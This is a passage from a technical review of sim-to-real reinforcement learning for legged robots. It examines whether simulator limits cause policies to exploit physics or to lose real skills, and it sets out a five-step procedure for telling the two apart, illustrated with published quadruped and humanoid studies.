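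They added uneven ground only after the midpoint of teacher training and kept it until the end, so the teacher could first learn the details of human movement without disturbances from the terrain. They also used a much lower learning rate on rough terrain (10⁻⁵, compared with a starting value of 10⁻³ on flat ground), so the policy changed slowly after the switch. The lower rate may have protected the human style as much as the timing did.

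The reasoning behind the delay is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare adding uneven ground later with adding it from the start. Their three ablation studies, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, tested other parts. The delay was also meant to preserve style, so it isn't direct evidence that late randomization produces a faster or bolder robot.

The teacher also received temporary help from an external force and torque on its torso. The force could carry up to three quarters of the robot's weight, similar to the weakened gravity that helped one of the *Athena-WBC* teachers balance. Zhang and colleagues intended the help to fade as the imitation improved, but the update rule in the paper increases it when the imitation is good. They did not measure the effect of this help separately either.

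The real G1 could sprint with a clear flight phase, but it shuffled at low speeds. The human recordings include slow shuffling, so the shuffle probably came from the data. In simulation, Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1 humanoid also took longer to reach high speeds than it did with a policy trained without human recordings. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the way people accelerate. Loosening the simulator's limits would not address the cause of either behavior.

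In *Barkour*, Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues (2023) also saved some of the randomization for the end of training. Barkour is an obstacle course for quadrupeds modeled on dog agility competitions, with weave poles, a steep ramp and a board to jump over. The researchers' robot completed it at about half the speed of a dog. They trained its jumping policy to run on flat ground and then to cross gaps, and finally fine-tuned it with more randomization.

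The researchers found that a standard set of randomizations worked well at speeds below 1 m/s, but they treated jumping and climbing the ramp as exceptions. This supports Xie and colleagues' expectation that movements faster than Laikago's would be harder to transfer. Removing randomization to make a robot less cautious could therefore do the most harm to the agile skills that the change was meant to recover.

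Barkour's ramp also shows that training can include conditions too harsh for the task. The ramp slopes at 30°, so the robot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.58 to stand on it without slipping. The researchers varied friction from 0.5 to 1.25. If they sampled that range evenly, the ramp was too slippery to stand on in about 10% of episodes, but the robot still learned to climb it.

Training the general walking policy on the ramp had not worked. A specialist policy succeeded after training on slopes that steepened from 5° to 33°, with mostly forward commands. This improvement came from the terrain curriculum and a narrower task. A navigation controller then chose which specialist to use at each obstacle. The quadruped in *ANYmal Parkour* (2024) likewise uses a planner to coordinate separately trained skills. Choosing the right skill at the right time can make a robot look bolder even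 if its simulator settings stay the same.

### Humanoid parkour in 2026

In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues made a humanoid more capable with a stricter training rule. They trained a Unitree G1 to cross stairs, ramps, gaps and platforms using only its legs. The real robot ran at up to 2.5 m/s, climbed platforms up to 32 cm high and crossed gaps of 50 cm.

The problem they addressed involves both short steps and an exploit. Policies that save energy tend to take shorter steps and put their feet on the nearest edge of a stair. This works in simulation, where contact physics is simplified, but a real foot that is only partly on a stair can slip off. To discourage it, Zhu and colleagues detected sharp edges in the simulated terrain and penalized the foot for entering the area around them:

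penalty ∝ Σ_i ‖d_i‖(‖v_i‖ + 0.001)

The sum covers sample points inside the foot, where d_i is how far a point has entered the area and v_i is its speed. A foot that scrapes quickly across an edge is therefore penalized more than one that rests there.

| Terrain | Simulated success, without → with penalty (%) | Real successes, without → with penalty | Share of foot supported in simulation, without → with penalty |
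|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100 → 100 | 8 → 10 of 10 | 0.68 → 0.77 |
| Stairs down | 99.82 → 99.95 | 6 → 10 of 10 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Deep gap | 99.94 → 100 | 3 → 8 of 10 | 0.21 → 0.84 |

The penalty hardly changed the success rates on these terrains in simulation, but on the real robot it raised the total from 17 successes in 30 trials to 28. Ten trials per terrain is few, but chance is unlikely to explain the combined difference. Zhu and colleagues kept the penalty throughout training. It restricts where the robot may step, but removing it for that reason would have made the real robot worse at crossing gaps.

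They also found that a robot can learn to avoid obstacles for reasons unrelated to physical limits. When trained with random speed and turning commands, it can learn to spin in place instead of crossing the obstacle. They fixed this by choosing a reachable flat spot on the terrain and calculating the commanded speed and direction from its position. In simulation, this method raised the success rate for stepping up onto a platform from 12% to 100%.

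Perception and human-like motion mattered just as much on that platform. The success rate was zero without depth images, and it was also zero without a reward for resembling reference movements, some of which were recorded from people. Neither the images nor the reward gives the simulated robot stronger motors or more grip.

*HuMBLE* also includes a parkour demonstration in which a G1 crosses courses with one or two boxes. A high-level policy that can sense the terrain combines the walking policy with separate policies for climbing up and down. Zhang and colleagues present the demonstration as an example use of their walking policy and don't report success rates, so it provides little evidence about which training settings made the climbs possible.

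The table lists the setting changes in these systems. "Lasting" means the change stayed in place through the end of training or on the robot.

| System | Setting changed | Temporary or lasting | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues, A1 | Obstacles penetrable at a cost | Temporary, 12 of 18 hours | Simulated climbing rose from 0% to 95% and leaping from 0% to 82%, probably helped by the automatic curriculum |
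| Zhuang and colleagues, A1 | Torque capped at 25 of 33.5 N·m | Lasting | Not isolated; 80% success on a 40 cm box and a 60 cm gap with the cap |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues, Solo-12 | Joint limits enforced weakly at first | Temporary | Not isolated; 85% success on a 40 cm step and 70% on a 35 cm gap |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues, Solo-12 | Damping gain lowered to 0.05, then raised to 0.2 | Temporary | Agile skills easier to discover, no figures |
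| Zhang and colleagues, G1 | Supporting force on the torso | Temporary | Not isolated |
| Zhang and colleagues, G1 | Uneven ground added after the midpoint of teacher training | Lasting once added | Meant to correct stiff ankles; timing not tested |
| Caluwaerts and colleagues, custom quadruped | More randomization in the last stage of jump training | Lasting once added | Not isolated; the robot jumps a 0.5 m board |
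| Zhu and colleagues, G1 | Penalty for stepping near edges | Lasting | Real successes rose from 17 to 28 of 30 |

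## How to tell a prevented exploit from a lost skill

Few of the parkour teams tested their changes one at a time, so their robots' agility doesn't show which settings had been holding it back. An engineer with a timid robot can learn more by working through five steps:

1. Log whether the suspected limit binds.
2. Relax that one setting, retrain with several random seeds, and see which behavior returns.
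3. Replay the behavior under measured motor limits, check its energy and contact forces, and run a sim-to-sim test.
4. Try it on hardware at rising intensity.
5. Look for independent proof that the motion is possible.

Robotics teams use each of these steps, but no published study appears to have applied all of them to a single setting. Shin and colleagues come closest with KAIST Hound, a 45 kg quadruped that they trained with and without its motors' torque–speed envelope. Suppose an engineer suspects that the envelope is making Hound slow.

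### Log whether the limit binds

Applied torque never exceeds the limit, so a log of it can't show how much the limit cut off. The engineer has to record the torque from the PD formula before the simulator limits it, together with the joint's speed.

Shin and colleagues measured the share of torque commands that fell outside the envelope in four repeated training runs, each with 160,000 samples per iteration from 400 simulated robots. The share was close to zero while the requested speeds were low and rose as they increased. The envelope therefore restricts fast running and is probably not the cause of a shuffle at 1 m/s.

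A limit can shape a robot's gait even if the finished policy seldom exceeds it. With the envelope in place, the share of Hound's torque requests that exceeded it settled at a fairly low level, because training discouraged them. The simulator cut off any excess torque, so requesting it gained the policy nothing, and the sudden change of target needed to request it still reduced its smoothness reward. The envelope therefore shaped the gait during training, which is a reason to log the whole of training, including the early stages.

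Averages can also hide a binding limit. A jump's push-off lasts about an eighth of a second, or 0.6% of a 20-second episode, so a cap that binds throughout the push-off would hardly show in the episode's average. Reporting the share of time the cap binds during the maneuver is better.

The equivalent measure for friction is how often a foot reaches its limit on sideways force. The measure for a filter is how much it changes the command. A penalty sets no limit, so the engineer has to compare the penalty incurred during the maneuver with the reward the maneuver brings.

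Loosening a limit is unlikely to help if the limit never binds during training. A limit that does bind could be blocking a skill, an exploit or nothing useful.

### Relax one setting and retrain

Loosening a limit after training often changes little, because the policy has already learned to stay within it, so the engineer needs to train new policies with the limit relaxed and everything else the same, including the amount of training.

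A single run of each version isn't enough. If a jump appears in 30% of training runs whatever the setting, there is a 21% chance that it appears in the relaxed run but not the strict one. With five runs of each, a jump that appeared in four relaxed runs and no strict runs would be much more convincing evidence. If the setting had no effect, all four runs with the jump would fall in the relaxed group only about one time in forty.

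If a skill reliably returns when the setting is relaxed, the setting helped suppress it. The real robot may still be unable to perform the skill, because exploits return in the same way.

Hound reached 6.5 m/s in simulation both with and without the envelope, so on this evidence the envelope wasn't slowing the robot, at least up to that speed. But many teams would have only the policy trained without the envelope, because robot description files usually give each joint a rectangular limit. Those teams would still need to find out whether the real robot could reach 6.5 m/s.

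### Replay the behavior under truthful physics

The engineer now runs the relaxed policy, without further training, in a simulator with measured limits. Shin and colleagues did this with the policy trained without the envelope. Once with the envelope imposed and once without, they accelerated the simulated Hound at 1 m/s² to a chosen speed, then averaged its reward over three seconds.

Below 3 m/s the envelope made no difference. From about 4 m/s it lowered the reward, and the reduction grew with speed. The policy's fast running therefore depended on torque that the real motors could not deliver.

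An energy check can reveal exploits that don't involve the motors. For a robot that starts at rest on rigid ground and has no springs,

ΔE ≤ Σ ∫ τ q̇ dt

where ΔE is the gain in the robot's kinetic and potential energy and the right side is the work done by all its joint motors. In the earlier example of a 30 kg robot pushing with three times its weight over 15 cm, the motors do 132 J of work, enough to raise the body 30 cm after take-off. If the simulated robot rises 50 cm instead, it has gained 191 J, and the simulator has supplied 59 J from nowhere.

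Contact forces need their own check because a simulator can reproduce a robot's motion while getting the forces wrong. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compared four simulated versions of a quadruped's leg dynamics with the real robot, which stood with one foot on a force plate and rocked its body five times a second. All four matched the measured rocking speed to within 5% of its range, but their errors in foot force differed widely, and a video comparison would have missed those differences.

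A sim-to-sim test can catch faults in a particular physics engine. *Around the World* (2026), a paper on a 270 g quadruped, replayed one policy in MuJoCo, Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab with the same fitted motor parameters. The replay exposed a severe failure in Isaac Gym, which held each torque command constant over several solver iterations. This interacted badly with the contact calculation because the robot's lower legs weighed only about a gram. The researchers found the fault before trying the policy on the robot, and trained the final version with a different motor interface.

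A useful measure is how much the same policy's performance changes between simulators. *UniLab* (2026) transfers policies in both directions between two simulators and keeps the reward weights from training, so that a difference in scoring isn't mistaken for a difference in physics. A drop in performance doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting the first simulator. As Morgenstein and colleagues point out, parameters fitted to a robot in one simulator may not work identically in another, so the second simulator could be the less accurate one.

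### Try it on hardware at rising intensity

Shin and colleagues ran the real Hound on a treadmill and raised the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s. They counted a speed as a success if the robot maintained it for 10 seconds.

| Version of Hound | Best speed on the treadmill (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 6.5 |
| Without a reward for a symmetrical gait | 6.0 |
| With the original, heavier feet | 5.5 |
| Without the envelope in training | 4.5 |

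The policy trained without the envelope fell at 5 m/s, but raising the speed gradually had given some warning. The gap between simulated and real reward grew for both policies up to about 3.5 m/s. Above that speed, it leveled off for the policy trained with the envelope but kept growing for the other until the fall. A gap that widens as speed increases is a good reason to stop testing before the robot breaks.

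These are single best speeds without repeated training runs, so the 0.5 m/s differences between neighboring rows could be partly luck. The 2 m/s loss from removing the envelope is harder to attribute to luck, especially since the replay had predicted trouble from about 4 m/s. Outdoors, the full method completed a 100 m run in all nine attempts. That is a strong result, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%.

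Protective equipment lets a team test motions that might fail. In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) first tried each new policy for a dancing humanoid under a crane, and tried it on the open floor only after a clean run under the crane. He also ran no trials when the battery was below 30–40%, which helps keep voltage sag from affecting the comparison.

Strict requirements for hardware trials can themselves lead to over-caution. *DeepInsight II* (2026) tested a humanoid motion on hardware only if it had succeeded in every simulated run and passed checks on posture, motors and contacts. That rule is sensible for an expensive robot, but it would stop a team looking for lost skills from trying a leap that succeeds in 90% of simulated runs. In the paper's matched trials, the real robot followed its targets less accurately than the simulated one, but with lower acceleration and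 jerk. Smoother movement on hardware therefore isn't evidence that a policy is over-cautious.

### Look for independent proof

Another controller might already have performed the motion. Before Hound, MIT's Cheetah 2 had run at 6.4 m/s using a controller not trained by reinforcement learning. This showed that an electric quadruped could run that fast, but it didn't prove that Hound could, because Hound's weight and motors were different. For an arm, a person performing the task by remote control would be stronger evidence, because the hardware is the same.

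If no such demonstration exists, the engineer can use trajectory optimization, which computes a motion directly from a physical model without training a policy. A solver searches for joint angles q, torques τ and foot forces f that satisfy

M(q) q̈ + h(q, q̇) = Sᵀτ + J(q)ᵀf

at every moment. M describes how mass is distributed, h covers gravity and forces that depend on speed, S assigns the torques to the motorized joints, and J relates the feet's motion to the joints. The solver also has to keep each torque inside the motor's envelope and each foot's sideways force within the friction limit. Shin and colleagues cite work on the MIT Humanoid that used measured motor curves in this way to find feasible acrobatic motions.

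A solution proves that the motion is possible in the model, but it assumes perfect knowledge of the robot's state, so a policy with noisy sensors might still be unable to perform it. A failed search proves less, because these solvers usually look near a starting guess and can miss a solution elsewhere. The search often takes less work than retraining, so an engineer may want to run it earlier.

### An impossible torque and a possible speed

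The unconstrained policy exploited the simulator by running with torques that the real motors cannot produce at those joint speeds. Running at 6.5 m/s was still a real skill, because the constrained policy did it on the real robot, with measured torques and joint speeds close to the simulated ones.

Both policies received the same speed command and met it with different motions. A failed replay is therefore evidence against one way of performing a task, but the task may still be possible. A team with only the unconstrained policy could have watched it fall at 5 m/s, concluded that Hound was too weak, and limited all future commands to 4.5 m/s. Hound would then have lost the skill of running at 5 m/s because one policy relied on an exploit.

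| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior returns and transfers to hardware | Lost skill | Move the setting to its measured value |
| Behavior returns but fails under truthful physics | Prevented exploit | Keep the truthful limit and retrain for the same task under it |
| Behavior does not return | Another cause | Check the reward, commands and exploration, then relax several settings together |
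| Behavior transfers but damages hardware | Safety choice | Decide how much wear or risk the behavior is worth |
| Behavior passes under truthful physics but fails on hardware | Undecided | Check sensors, delay and the deployed software |

The peak torque limit is an example of a safety choice, because a motor may briefly exceed its recommended ceiling. A policy trained with a higher ceiling might therefore jump higher on the real robot but shorten the motor's life, and no simulator test can determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

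### When both simulators share an error

A sim-to-sim test can only expose errors that differ between the simulators. The replay in *Around the World* exposed a fault in one engine, but it would not have exposed an error in the fitted motor parameters, because all three engines used the same ones.

Rotor inertia is easy to get wrong in the same way. Isaac Gym's default of zero causes a visible failure in MuJoCo, but a smaller error might go unnoticed. Suppose the true value is 0.005 kg·m², the figure *SKooP* used in its MuJoCo tests, and a team copies 0.001 into both simulators. A joint accelerating at 1,000 rad/s² would then need 1 N·m to turn its rotor in simulation but 5 N·m on the real robot. Both simulators would understate the required torque by 4 N·m, and a kick that relied on this error would pass the test.

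Two simulators may also run on the same physics engine. SAPIEN and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, and *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* found objects shooting out of containers in benchmarks built on each of them. This happened far less often in MuJoCo, and the objects moved more slowly, so MuJoCo would have been a better cross-check.

Adjusting the second simulator until the policy does well defeats the purpose of testing in it. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), the same policy's heading swayed from side to side in Isaac Gym, while its feet drifted in MuJoCo. A different friction setting reduced the drift, but the paper attributes the improvement to unrealistic grip.

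An engineer can reduce the risk by listing every value that both simulators take from the same source, such as the robot description or the motor model, and measuring the ones the behavior depends on.

### When a skill needs two settings relaxed

Relaxing one setting at a time may not restore a skill that two settings block together. In the earlier example of a robot at a gap, suppose the simulator's torque cap limits the push to 1.8 times body weight and the effort penalty is 6. If the engineer raises only the torque cap, the robot can cross, but it still stops because stopping earns 3 points and jumping earns 2.5. If the engineer lowers only the penalty, the robot still lands short. After these two tests, the engineer might wrongly rule out both settings. With both relaxed, jumping earns 6.5 points and the skill returns.

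A better approach is to relax all the suspected settings together and then restore them one by one. With five settings, this takes six sets of training runs, while testing every combination takes 32. If the skill disappears when one setting is restored, that setting contributes to the loss.

Restoring settings one at a time can fail in the opposite case, when relaxing either of two settings is enough to bring back the skill. Suppose the effort penalty is 4 and slippery ground limits the jump's success rate to 70%, so that jumping earns 1.5 points. Lowering the penalty to 2 raises this to 3.5, and improving the grip until 90% of jumps succeed raises it to 4.5. Either change makes jumping better than stopping. If both settings are relaxed, restoring just one leaves the skill in place, so that setting looks harmless. A team with enough computing time should therefore also start from the original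 settings and relax them one at a time.

### When a behavior is part exploit and part skill

The best-documented mixed case comes from robot navigation. In the Habitat simulator, a robot that hit a wall could slide along it, whereas a real robot stops. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that trained robots used this sliding to take shortcuts through space that a real robot couldn't enter.

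In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) trained simulated robots to find the place shown in a photograph. One design succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when trained and tested with sliding, and in 31.7% when trained and tested without it. This difference does not measure the exploit alone, because robots without sliding often got stuck against walls, which also made the task harder to learn. Another design, whose vision network had already learned to judge the relative position of two images, fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%.

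Monaci and colleagues also found that some of what the robots learned with sliding still helped in the realistic setting when the researchers transferred the vision network's weights. The robots had learned an exploit, cutting corners, and a partly transferable skill, comparing what they saw with the photograph. They had also learned this visual skill less well than they could have without sliding.

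If the engineer evaluates such a behavior only as a whole, it returns, fails under truthful physics, and looks like an exploit to discard. It is better to restore the truthful setting, continue training from the existing weights, and test each part of the behavior separately. The continued policy can then be compared with one trained from scratch under the truthful setting. If the continued policy does better after the same total amount of training, it probably kept something useful.

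### When the sensors are at fault

A policy can pass every physics check and still fall because of its sensor readings. Shehata trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance. The second version of the policy finished the dance only on a foam mat, with someone steadying the robot by hand. A team could easily have blamed the simulator's motor or friction settings and tightened them.

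The main fault appeared to be in the position estimate. The real robot's estimate of its location drifts, but the policy had trained with noise that averaged to zero, so it had learned to rely on the estimate. On hardware, it kept correcting for an error that grew over time. Shehata added drift to the simulated observations for the third version, and with it the robot danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a rope. The simulated reward fell from 40.3 to 35.4, so choosing by reward would have favored the policy that did worse on the robot.

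The comparison is reasonable evidence that drift mattered, but it doesn't show how much, because the third version also received another 10,000 training iterations and the floor, operator and session were not matched between versions. The third version still fell during steps on one leg, which later versions addressed by changing the dance.

An engineer can test whether drift in the robot's position estimate explains a policy's failure by adding the measured drift to the policy's observations in a simulator with accurate physics. If the simulated robot falls too, the drift is enough to explain the failure. The reverse test is to give the real robot a more accurate position from a motion-capture system and check whether it still falls.

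The deployed software is also worth checking. Some of Shehata's policies worked well in simulation but made the real robot tremble, veer and fall. The file that carried the policy to the robot also contained settings such as joint stiffness and damping. Randomization from training had leaked into this file, but it loaded without an error message. Filtering the actions more heavily to reduce the trembling would have slowed the robot without fixing the cause.

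### Published methods for detecting exploits

Several published methods look for exploits in a more automated way. They overlap with parts of the procedure, mostly the replay and hardware steps.

Muratore and colleagues treat exploitation as a statistical bias. Their SPOTA method guards against the overestimate that comes from training on only n sampled worlds, which they call the simulation optimization bias:

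b = E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

where Ĵ_n is the average reward over the sampled worlds. SPOTA's comparison with reference policies catches a policy that relies on peculiarities of a few worlds. It can't catch an error that all the worlds share. If every simulated motor can deliver unlimited torque, the reference policies will exploit that too and may do no better than the candidate.

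Kadian and colleagues tested a simulator against hardware by scanning a laboratory, running nine navigation models in both the real room and its simulated copy, and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. For success rates, the correlation was only 0.18 with the settings of a 2019 competition, but it rose to 0.844 after they adjusted the simulator. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations in sim and real environments?* (2023) later used the same measure for manipulation. A standard benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, compared with 0.895 for simulations designed to match the real setup.

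A low correlation is a useful warning, but a high one doesn't rule out over-caution. If a torque cap keeps every model from jumping, the simulator can still rank them correctly by how well they walk.

Prediction accuracy can be an even less reliable guide. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* fine-tuned 18 copies of a neural-network simulator on new physics data. Policies could learn to walk in the original simulator. All 18 copies predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Running a policy already known to walk in each simulator was a more promising check, and it ranked the simulators well in a secondary test. The tests used no hardware, but an engineer could apply the same check to ordinary simulators. If a policy can make the real robot jump but not the simulated one, something in the simulator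 may be too conservative.

SimuGuard, the tool presented in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, comes closest to the replay step. It records every physics step and flags an object that suddenly starts moving at a contact, unless gravity or the robot's push could explain its speed. In one episode, a 10 g can gained 2.4 J while the robot wasn't touching it. SimuGuard then replays the episode exactly and can change one physical parameter shortly before the event, so any difference in outcome comes from that change.

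Its flags still need human review. Engineers confirmed 37 of 40 flagged clips on one task, but only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked on two other benchmarks. A team that tightened its simulator after every flag would often be fixing a fault that didn't exist.

None of these methods retrains a policy with a setting relaxed, so they can find exploits but not skills the setting removed. The capability-bottleneck test from *Athena-WBC* comes closer because it changes the training method and checks which failed motions become possible.

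SimuGuard also compares a cautious limit with a repair. PhysX had been wrongly detecting overlaps between objects and pushing the objects apart within a single step. Limiting the speed of that push to 1 m/s for whole episodes stopped most of the violent motion, but one policy's success rate at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. After the researchers corrected the threshold that caused the false overlaps, the same policy succeeded in all 20 trials of that task. On 39 other tasks, it succeeded in 719 of 780 trials, compared with 721 before.
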